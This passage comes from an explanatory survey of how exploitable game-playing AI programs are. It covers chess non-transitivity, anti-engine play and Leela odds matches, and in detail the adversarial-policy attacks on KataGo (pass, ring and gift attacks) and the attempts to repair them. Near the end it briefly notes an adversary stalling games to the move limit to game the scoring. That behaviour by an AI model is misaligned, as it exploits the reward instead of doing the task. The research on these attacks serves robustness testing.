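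The extra 20 points from choosing a player are closer to exploitation, because the choice relied on how AlphaZero in particular had performed against each style. For each opening, the researchers looked up which players had scored best against AlphaZero in other games from that position. A person studying a fixed program would do something similar, although the researchers had results from hundreds of games per opening.

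These results fall well short of a reliable way to beat AlphaZero. None of the players had trained specifically to beat it, and an advantage of 50 Elo points still leaves AlphaZero with an expected score of about 43%. The puzzles also don't show that an opponent could exploit the blind spots, because the researchers placed the pieces by hand. An opponent would have to reach such a position in a real game against AlphaZero.

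Zahavy and colleagues also compared six ways of pairing the players during training, including self-play and methods that favour difficult opponents. None was clearly better than the others. They suggest this is because chess is mostly transitive, so training has few cycles to escape.

### Cycles among human players

Human games offer a separate test of whether chess has cycles. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on databases of more than a billion games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and calculated its score against every other band, averaging results with White and Black. If two bands had not played each other in one colour combination, the researchers used the score that Elo predicts.

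They then applied the two measures that Czarnecki and colleagues used on artificial players, counting circles of three and sorting the strategies into Nash clusters. In every year they studied and on both websites, cycling was greatest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and decreased towards both ends of the scale. Most players had ratings in this range. The researchers suggest that players get stuck at this level because they have to learn answers to many different styles. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

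A rating band is a poor substitute for a strategy, though, since it combines thousands of people who play differently. Neighbouring bands also score almost equally against each other, so a small chance difference can create a cycle. The researchers also filled gaps with Elo predictions, which contain no cycles. These gaps were probably more common among very weak and very strong players, which could make both ends look narrower than they are.

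*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games, including chess, are mainly transitive even where Elo predicts results badly. For example, player A might beat both B and C slightly more than half the time, while B almost always beats C. Elo can rank B above A even though these results contain no cycle. So a surprising result against one opponent is not enough to show that chess styles beat one another in cycles. Even if the cycles among average human players are real, they are weak evidence about programs far above that level.

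### Anti-computer chess

People have beaten chess engines by playing for positions that engines evaluate badly. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a fast game from 2008 in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board. He then gave up both rooks, so Rybka's evaluation showed it winning even though it could not break through.

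The next step relied on the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. To avoid a draw, Rybka advanced a pawn and weakened its own position. Nakamura broke through and gave checkmate after 271 moves. Mackenzie's *More on computers and humans* describes a similar blocked game in which the computer twice moved its pieces aimlessly, then pushed a pawn shortly before the limit.

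Strong players also avoided the positions where engines played best. In a 2008 handicap match against Rybka 3, the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili began every game as White by advancing the queen's pawn. ChessBase's *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* suggests he did this partly to avoid open positions.

Rybka evaluated positions using rules written by people and was not a self-play program. Nakamura exploited the way those rules valued extra pieces. His game shows that a person can predict a fixed program's mistake and bring it about, but it doesn't show that self-play produces the same mistake. Zahavy and colleagues report that successful anti-computer games became rarer as engines improved.

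Leela Chess Zero is a newer open-source self-play program based on AlphaZero's methods. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela saved a lost position against another engine, Stockfish, by building a fortress. After Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions, its evaluation still put it ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. A related Leela network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% before any search.

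### Playing Leela with an extra piece

In recent years, many people have practised against versions of Leela that start without one or more of their pieces. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that five such bots had played a million games on Lichess by 6 December 2025, about 700,000 of them without a queen. These are some of their results in short matches, where each player had only a few minutes for the whole game:

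| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Levy Rozman | Won 3–2 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 2–14 |
| Knight | Alexei Sarana | Lost 0.5–12.5 |

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, reported Nakamura's results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Rozman's and Sarana's in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. He also wrote Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a public contest at queen-for-knight odds, where Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up one knight.

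The contest offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants. After Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, Xiong won the prize, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. He said earlier practice against the queen-odds bots had helped. No one else who played the slower games scored even half the points.

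Xiong may have learned the bot's habits, or become faster at playing with such a large advantage. Other players did notice that Leela would usually allow a draw by repetition when it was far behind. They could use this habit to get a draw, but a player who starts with a queen for a knight should be winning, so a draw is a worse result than they should expect.

Leela often kept the position closed in these games, which made it hard for the opponent to use the extra pieces. Nakamura had used a closed position against an engine in 2008, but here the engine benefited from one.

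These results can't show whether people could exploit Leela in an ordinary game. Leela begins each odds game in a lost position, so its opponent can win through normal good play without finding a weakness. The bots also play differently from ordinary Leela. Sadler explains that they use a setting that favors keeping the game tense over playing the objectively best moves, even if this means giving up more pawns. Their operators change the networks and opening moves from time to time, so players don't face a completely fixed opponent.

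### Why search may matter

No documented method lets a person repeatedly beat a full-strength self-play chess engine from the normal starting position. Even against an early version of Leela, the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored only 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

Engines have improved greatly since then. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3692 and the first Stockfish at an estimated 2747, so the first version would be expected to win none of 100 games between them. Leela has recently beaten Stockfish in several tournaments, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength.

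Much of this strength comes from search. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays the network's preferred move without searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a Leela bot without search reached ratings just over 2600 in fast games on Lichess, clearly below the best human players. A person therefore has a realistic chance against the network alone. Search can catch mistakes that the opponent would punish within a few moves. Lichess estimated that Leela would have avoided its blunder against Tang with just a quarter of a second of search.

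Search is less reliable if the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches. In the original Penrose position, a lightly trained AlphaZero first predicted a win for White and then, after searching, a loss. The correct result is a draw. Zahavy and colleagues also describe tests by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which the best Leela network failed to solve every fortress after a million simulations, often because it hadn't examined the right move enough. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to create positions that still take Stockfish a long time to solve.

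Draws may also protect chess programs from exploitation. A program that misjudges a fortress will often draw a game it could have won, which isn't enough for an opponent trying to beat it. Rybka lost to Nakamura because it avoided the draw at the wrong moment.

None of these chess studies trained an adversary against a frozen program, so they can't rule out a rare counter-strategy. In Go, Wang and colleagues trained such an adversary, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

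## Opponents trained to beat a fixed Go program

Nobody can calculate the best response to a full-strength Go program, so researchers train an adversary against a frozen copy of it, called the victim. Such tests have exposed serious weaknesses in simulated robots, KataGo and a copy of AlphaZero.

### The victim as part of the game

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on both players. Let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability that the game moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the adversary takes action *a* and the victim takes action *b*. If the victim follows a fixed policy *π*, the adversary only has to deal with

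*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where the sum covers the victim's possible actions. The victim now works like the dice in backgammon: its moves may be uncertain, but their probabilities never change, so the adversary faces a one-player task.

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players take each side equally often, the value of the game is 0. An adversary that wins a share *w* of its games scores 2*w* − 1 on average, so the victim's exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1. A win rate of 90% gives a bound of 0.8. A win rate below 50% gives no useful bound, since a copy of the victim would win half its games.

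A program can be much more exploitable than a trained adversary's winnings suggest. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit poker, and it won 1.259 big blinds per hand. An older method designed for poker, limited to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds, had won 4.020 big blinds per hand from the original Slumbot. But in seven small games where the exact answer is known, the newer method earned between 95% and 99.9% of what a perfect counter would earn against approximate equilibrium strategies.

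### Simulated robots

The attack on KataGo grew out of *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which studied simulated robots. An earlier project had trained the victim agents by self-play against randomly chosen older opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a two-legged runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing as the blocker, learned to stop the runner without ever standing up. It fell over and lay in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell too, without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker by replacing the runner's observations of the blocker's position with a typical starting position.

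| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate when the runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it cannot see an ordinary blocker, as one would expect, but it is almost completely protected when it cannot see the adversary. The adversary must therefore win through what the runner observes. Blockers that lay motionless or moved at random won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

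The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because those robots receive fewer measurements of their opponent's body, which gives the adversary less to manipulate.

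The successful attacks prove that the victims had not reached an equilibrium with their training partners. But these robots were clumsy by human standards and did not search ahead, so a much stronger program might not have had such weaknesses.

### A copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues tried the same idea on two Go programs that they had trained with AlphaZero's method. One learned to forecast the final result of each game, while the other learned from forecasts made 25 steps later. The first won only 23% of its games against the second. However, an adversary trained against the first won about 20% of its games, while one trained against the second won about 40%. The program that lost the direct match may therefore be harder to exploit, but the evidence is weak because both adversaries won less than half their games and may have needed more training.

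The researchers then started the adversary against a weaker AlphaZero that simulated only one continuation per move, then raised the number to 10, and so on up to the usual 800. Timbers and colleagues report that this raised the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. Even 65% is well above half and shows a real weakness.

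The victim program is not public and has never played a human, so its strength is less clear. By comparing it indirectly with other programs, Wang and colleagues estimate that it was somewhere between the level of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

### Victim-play against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The project began with a position that one of them had composed by hand. Black can always win from this position by connecting a few groups of stones, but when KataGo played it out against a copy of itself, Black lost 40% of the time. To show that KataGo could be exploited in a real game, the researchers needed an adversary that started from an empty board.

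The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its move probabilities and forecast, but not its weights, the numbers inside the network. During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues train their adversary with a method they call victim-play. It works like KataGo's self-play, except that a frozen copy of KataGo plays the other side. The adversary learns only from positions where it is the one to move, because learning from the rest would teach it to imitate KataGo.

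The adversary's search also needed changing. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the other side's replies, but the adversary plays nothing like its victim. When it is the adversary's turn in an imagined continuation, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* × *p*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*))

Here *V*(*c*) is the average forecast after move *c*, *p*(*c*) is the probability the adversary's network gives that move, and *α* is a constant. *N* is the number of positions examined so far from this point, and *n*(*c*) is the number of those that follow the move. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second those the search has rarely examined. On the victim's turn, the search instead picks a move at random, weighted by KataGo's own probabilities.

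This method predicts KataGo accurately only if KataGo plays without search. A more exact method runs KataGo's whole search for every reply the adversary considers, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. If the adversary examines 600 positions and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, one move takes about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues therefore used the less exact method for their main results.

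The adversary's network needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It started from random weights, so at first it would have lost nearly every game against the finished program. The researchers therefore trained it against earlier versions of KataGo, which the developers had published from throughout the program's training, and moved it up to a stronger version when it won often enough. The longer of their two training programmes had 28 stages. The adversary first had to beat ten earlier versions and then the latest one, all playing without search. It then faced the latest version with a search budget that rose in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits.

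### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited how a game of Go ends. When both players pass in a row, play stops and the players count points. Under the computer rules in these tests, a player scores for each of their stones on the board and for empty areas that border only their stones. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them, but the computer rules leave such stones in place unless the territory around them is completely secure.

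The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the areas around them. KataGo lost this way in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and it could not exploit KataGo at all at 32 visits or more. Even an opponent that placed its stones at random won every game against an earlier version of KataGo playing without search.

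Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because its settings made it play like a person. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned those settings off, and that KataGo had trained on these rules more often than on any others. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules it was given. The mistake is still weak evidence about its skill at Go, because a human opponent would probably have accepted that KataGo had won.

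Wang and colleagues wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was almost as strong as the original and won about 46% of its games against it.

The patch also created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so neither player should. The original KataGo could pass in these positions, but the patched version had to play and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program, although this adversary lost to the original.

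### The cyclic attack

The researchers next trained an adversary against the patched program, and it found the ring weakness. In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. A surrounded group is in danger unless it can break out, capture some of the surrounding stones, or enclose separate spaces that the opponent can't fill.

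An expert player on the team described a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move:

1. The adversary opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo gives itself more than a 90% chance of winning.
2. At move 20, the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones gradually join into a ring.
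3. From move 74, the adversary spends more than a hundred moves placing stones around the outside of the ring. KataGo now has enemy stones on both sides of its group.
4. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere. At move 189 the adversary closes the last way out, and KataGo can no longer avoid losing the ring or the game.

A player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In games that KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

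The attack tends to win or lose by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, shows eight games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. The adversary won six by 90 to 168 points and lost the other two by 128 and 283.

The next table gives the main results for the adversary at 600 visits per move. The last column is the lower bound on exploitability, calculated as 2*w* − 1.

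| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The results against the original program show that the attack doesn't depend on the patch. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker played only 50 games at that level, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, but even at 58% KataGo loses more often than it wins.

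### How far search helps

KataGo resists better when it searches more. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

These games came from an earlier stage of the adversary's training. The finished adversary set traps that were harder to detect because a search had to follow the right line further to find them. In the earlier games, the quickest capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. In games that the finished adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The expert also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

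A better adversary would probably win more often than the table shows. The expert examined ten of the adversary's losses and found that it had missed a chance to capture the ring in four of them. One reason was that its search modeled KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead, so the adversary sometimes delayed a capture when it predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended.

### The cost of finding the counter

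Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,900 days. An earlier version of the adversary used only 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

The gap in games was even larger, with the adversary training on about 1 million to KataGo's 57 million. Each of the adversary's games took more compute on average because the victim searched so heavily in the later stages of training. Finding the counter therefore took much less compute than training KataGo, but it would still have kept one processor busy for six years.

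### A circle of players

Wang and colleagues showed that their adversary beats KataGo without being better at Go, by having people play against it. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

No professional took part in these tests, but there is good indirect evidence that KataGo would beat one. ELF OpenGo, an older program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo early in its own development. The adversary therefore beats a program that appears to be stronger than professionals, even though it loses to amateurs.

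This is a real example of the champion, the amateur and the specialist described earlier. If ratings earned against ordinary opponents determined the result, the adversary would never beat KataGo, so its wins come almost entirely from the match-up. The result also fits poorly with the idealised spinning-top game, because the circle of wins among a novice, a superhuman program and the adversary would put all three in the same layer.

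The test against people put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because its search predicted their moves as if KataGo were choosing them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary also did worse against versions of KataGo it hadn't trained against.

### Other Go programs

The researchers also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs that had learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves its new opponents made.

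These win rates are too low to give a useful bound on either program's exploitability. But a player of novice strength should practically never beat a program that defeats professionals, and this one won 13 times. The simplest explanation is that all three programs share the weakness to some extent. People who learned the attack later used it by hand to beat several Go programs, including these two, which supports this explanation.

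### An error that doesn't depend on style

The cyclic attack exploits a stable error in how KataGo judges rings of stones, rather than a narrow style of play. KataGo could choose its first moves at random and still misjudge a ring later in the game.

To isolate the error, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed only in the colour of one stone or of two adjacent stones. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best next moves, the safety of any group or the likely winner. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested that the network counts the same empty points more than once as information travels round the ring, but researchers disagree about the cause.

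A player's style can still affect how often an error comes up. A very early version of KataGo, far weaker than the final one, lost less often to the fully trained adversary. The researchers think it judged the positions no better but tended to make unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of these happened to save the group. The final version had learned to avoid such moves, which normally makes a player better.

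KataGo also had a weakness other than the ring. Less than halfway through its training, the adversary was winning by surrounding large groups that were nearly out of empty points, and most of these groups didn't form a ring. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The ring attack became the main one later, and it worked reliably against KataGo with search only near the end of the adversary's training.

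### Why self-play had not exposed it

Large rings are rare in normal Go, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them in its 57 million games. A rare situation can become familiar in training if one player gains by creating it, but in self-play both sides use the same network and make the same misjudgement. If one side formed a vulnerable ring, the other would also evaluate it as safe and would have no reason to spend a hundred moves surrounding it. The ring would usually survive, and the result of the game would seem to confirm the network's evaluation.

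Each part of the attack also looks bad by itself. The adversary gives up most of the board, adds stones to a doomed group and ends up with nothing if the capture fails. A strong player's network would give such moves a very low probability, much like hiding an army in the earlier ambush example. The adversary started with random weights, so it had not already learned to avoid them. Its opponent also reliably failed to defend, so training rewarded the strategy even though it is terrible against most players.

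The same programs also have trouble with some common patterns, such as ladders. A ladder is a chase across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time, and it is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Because a ladder can run for dozens of moves and depend on a stone on the far side of the board, self-play programs sometimes misjudge it even with thousands of visits. People noticed this, and KataGo now uses a separate hand-written routine to help with ladders. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the pass or ring weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

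### The attacker's advantages

A frozen program does not learn from its defeats, whereas a person who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. Anything the adversary learned about a version of KataGo therefore remained true for as long as it practised against that version. The adversary could also query KataGo's network before choosing each move, which no player can do with a human opponent.

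These conditions are realistic for a program that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a private copy and play against it as many times as necessary. Gleave and colleagues argue that the conditions are also realistic for safety-critical systems, because developers normally test such a system and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

An attacker does worse without a copy of the program, as the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show. Changing the weights can also disrupt a specialised adversary. As the pass adversary learned to beat the latest KataGo in nearly every game, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%. But an attacker who can download each new version can resume training, as Wang and colleagues did after KataGo's developers began training it to handle rings.

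## Attempts to repair the Go programs

A repair also tests what causes a weakness, because it changes one thing about the program and leaves the rest alone. Researchers have tried adding rings to KataGo's training, training it against a series of adversaries, and replacing its type of neural network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked all three repaired programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The old ring attack almost always failed, but a newly trained adversary won most of its games against each one, usually with a different kind of ring.

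Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem. The programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and a program doesn't have to play worse to become harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that would make no losing mistakes that an ordinary player would avoid, and that would take a lot of resources to attack. A program that loses to the ring attack falls far short of the first goal, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could capture the stones inside the ring.

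### Three possible causes

Until recently, strong Go programs used convolutional neural networks. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves one step per layer. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains how this could lead to a rule for judging groups that fails on rings.

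A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. A network could count them by passing a running total from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total from its neighbour on one side and passes the result to its neighbour on the other. This gives the correct count for a row of stones, because the passing stops at the ends. A ring has no ends, so the total keeps going round and the network counts the same liberties again.

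Suppose a ring of 20 stones has only two liberties left, each touching one stone. After 40 layers, the messages have gone round the ring twice in each direction. A stone that touches neither liberty would receive a count of four from each side, so the ring would seem to have eight liberties instead of two. If the same stones were in a row, the count would be correct.

A correct rule would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu argues that normal games do little to train the network to do this. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

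Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the right explanation. Another participant objected that KataGo can solve other problems in which a group surrounds enemy stones. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo's judgement also recovers when someone breaks the ring but leaves the stones inside it surrounded. He had also tried ring positions on the self-play programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly.

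Wu's explanation is a combination of too few examples and the design of the network. Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a possible cause, because a program whose only opponent makes the same mistakes may settle into a local equilibrium.

Each explanation implies a different repair. If KataGo trained on too few rings, adding more should fix the problem. If convolutions cause the weakness, a network without them should not have it. If the cause is self-play against an opponent that plays the same way, changing the network won't help, but training against more varied opponents should.

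### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began positional adversarial training, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. As online players found other vulnerable rings, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. After about two months, he reported that KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically, and that some types of ring were harder to learn than others.

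The training worked against the old adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, the May 2023 network won 94% of 2,000 games against that adversary, even without search. Without this training, KataGo had lost every such game.

The attackers then resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network, and the adversary started winning again. It now built its ring near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on rings. All the adversaries in the next table used 600 visits per move.

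| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
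| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The 17.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 40 games. The 56% against the May 2024 network means that network's exploitability at 65,536 visits is at least 0.12.

In February 2024, Wu responded to the attacks on the December network by adding positions from the gift attack and the second retrained ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 against the repaired network, and it learned to win by building larger, more oblong rings.

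This last step took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. All of the adversary's training, including the earlier steps, used 9%. The researchers stopped while the adversary's win rate was still rising, because games take longer when KataGo searches more.

Training on more ring positions made KataGo harder to attack but didn't fix the problem. The second retrained adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original had used more varied shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary had to specialise because KataGo's extra training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

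Go programs also used to misplay the "flying dagger", a complicated pattern of opening moves in a corner, until KataGo trained on hand-written examples. A set of examples can cover much of the flying dagger because it is a fairly specific sequence. But rings can vary in size, location and contents, and KataGo seems to have learned particular kinds of ring instead of what they have in common.

### The gift attack

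Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, by training an early version of the original adversary against the December 2023 network. They used a version saved before the adversary had learned to attack rings.

The attack depends on superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position on the board. The adversary prepares a place where KataGo can add a stone next to one of its own, which allows the adversary to capture both. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but here that would recreate the position from just before it added its stone. The version of superko in these games forbids this, even though it would be the adversary's turn instead of KataGo's.

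*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the attackers' website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. At move 344, it needlessly sacrifices two stones. The adversary captures them and uses the space to save a large group that should have died. KataGo is still ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

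KataGo's network receives as input which moves superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. The gift would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

At 512 visits, KataGo is well above the superhuman level, which Tseng and colleagues put at 64 visits for this network. The gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more, probably because the damage follows within a few moves, whereas a ring of stones that cannot be saved may stay on the board much longer.

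The gift attack rarely worked against other KataGo networks, which raised the possibility that the training on rings had caused the weakness. Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the attack, so he thinks the adversary had specialised in leading the December network into such positions. If so, the weakness predated the training on rings, which had not fixed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

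Adding positions by hand requires someone to notice each new weakness. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training, in which KataGo and an adversary take turns to learn:

1. They began with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the adversary that had learned to beat it.
2. They trained KataGo with 82% of its games in self-play and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. They stopped when its results against the adversary no longer improved.
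3. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary against it, usually raising KataGo's visits as the adversary got better.
4. They used the new adversary for the next round of defence, and repeated the process until they had completed nine rounds.

In games against the adversary, KataGo learned only from its own moves, which made up about 10% of its training data. In preliminary tests, a larger share often made KataGo weaker in normal play, and a share of 5% or less slowed its learning against the adversary.

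In each defence, KataGo with 256 visits soon beat the adversary it was training against in over 95% of games. But it seldom reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very badly by normal standards.

The next adversary usually found another ring that worked. In one round the adversary made the group inside the ring very large, and in later rounds much smaller. Some adversaries put kos (places where the players can keep recapturing a single stone, subject to the rule against repetition) inside the ring. The last adversary usually made a small diamond. An amateur who could defend against one of these rings could almost certainly defend against the others in the same way.

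The researchers tested the final KataGo against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, and two fresh adversaries that had never played the versions from earlier rounds. One started from the early version that had learned nothing about rings, and the other from the original ring adversary.

| Adversary | KataGo at 512 visits | KataGo at 4,096 visits | KataGo at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
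| Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh, from the early version | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh, from the ring adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

(The figures are the adversary's win rates, and a dash marks a setting left out of the main results.)

The adversary that started without any knowledge of rings still ended up attacking one. It leads KataGo to connect parts of its ring with "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones separated by a gap of two points. If the opponent plays on one point, the player can normally play on the other and stay connected. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which fills one of its own last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of several adversary stones that were about to be lost anyway.

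This adversary needed only 5% as much computation as the KataGo it attacked. At 4,096 visits, however, its win rate was 4%, and further training did not seem to help. KataGo was still vulnerable at that setting to the ninth adversary, whose attack worked even at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against KataGo with at most 512. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the two fresh adversaries, KataGo would have looked nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

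Adversary training is unpredictable. The original adversary trained for hundreds of processor-days with little progress before it suddenly found a ring attack that worked against much deeper search. Training can also go wrong. At one stage, the gift adversary was prolonging 59% of its games to the move limit, where the final position decided the winner. It stopped only after the researchers made these games score worse than an ordinary loss.

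The repair made KataGo harder to exploit with rings but weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 version won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds of defence, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

### Forgetting or failing to generalise

In the online discussion with Wu, another participant had predicted that this kind of training would repeat in a cycle. KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, and the adversary would then move to another. While learning to defend the new corner, KataGo would forget how to defend the first, and the adversary could eventually return to it.

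Across the nine rounds, later versions of KataGo still beat the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries generally beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The training data for each defence included games from all the previous rounds, which probably helped KataGo retain what it had learned.

KataGo's trouble was therefore mainly with new rings. It could remember how to answer nine adversaries without learning a rule that also worked against the next one. By contrast, the plain self-play agents in AlphaStar's tests forgot how to beat their own past versions. Keeping old opponents in training can prevent such forgetting, but it doesn't prepare an agent for an opponent it has never played.

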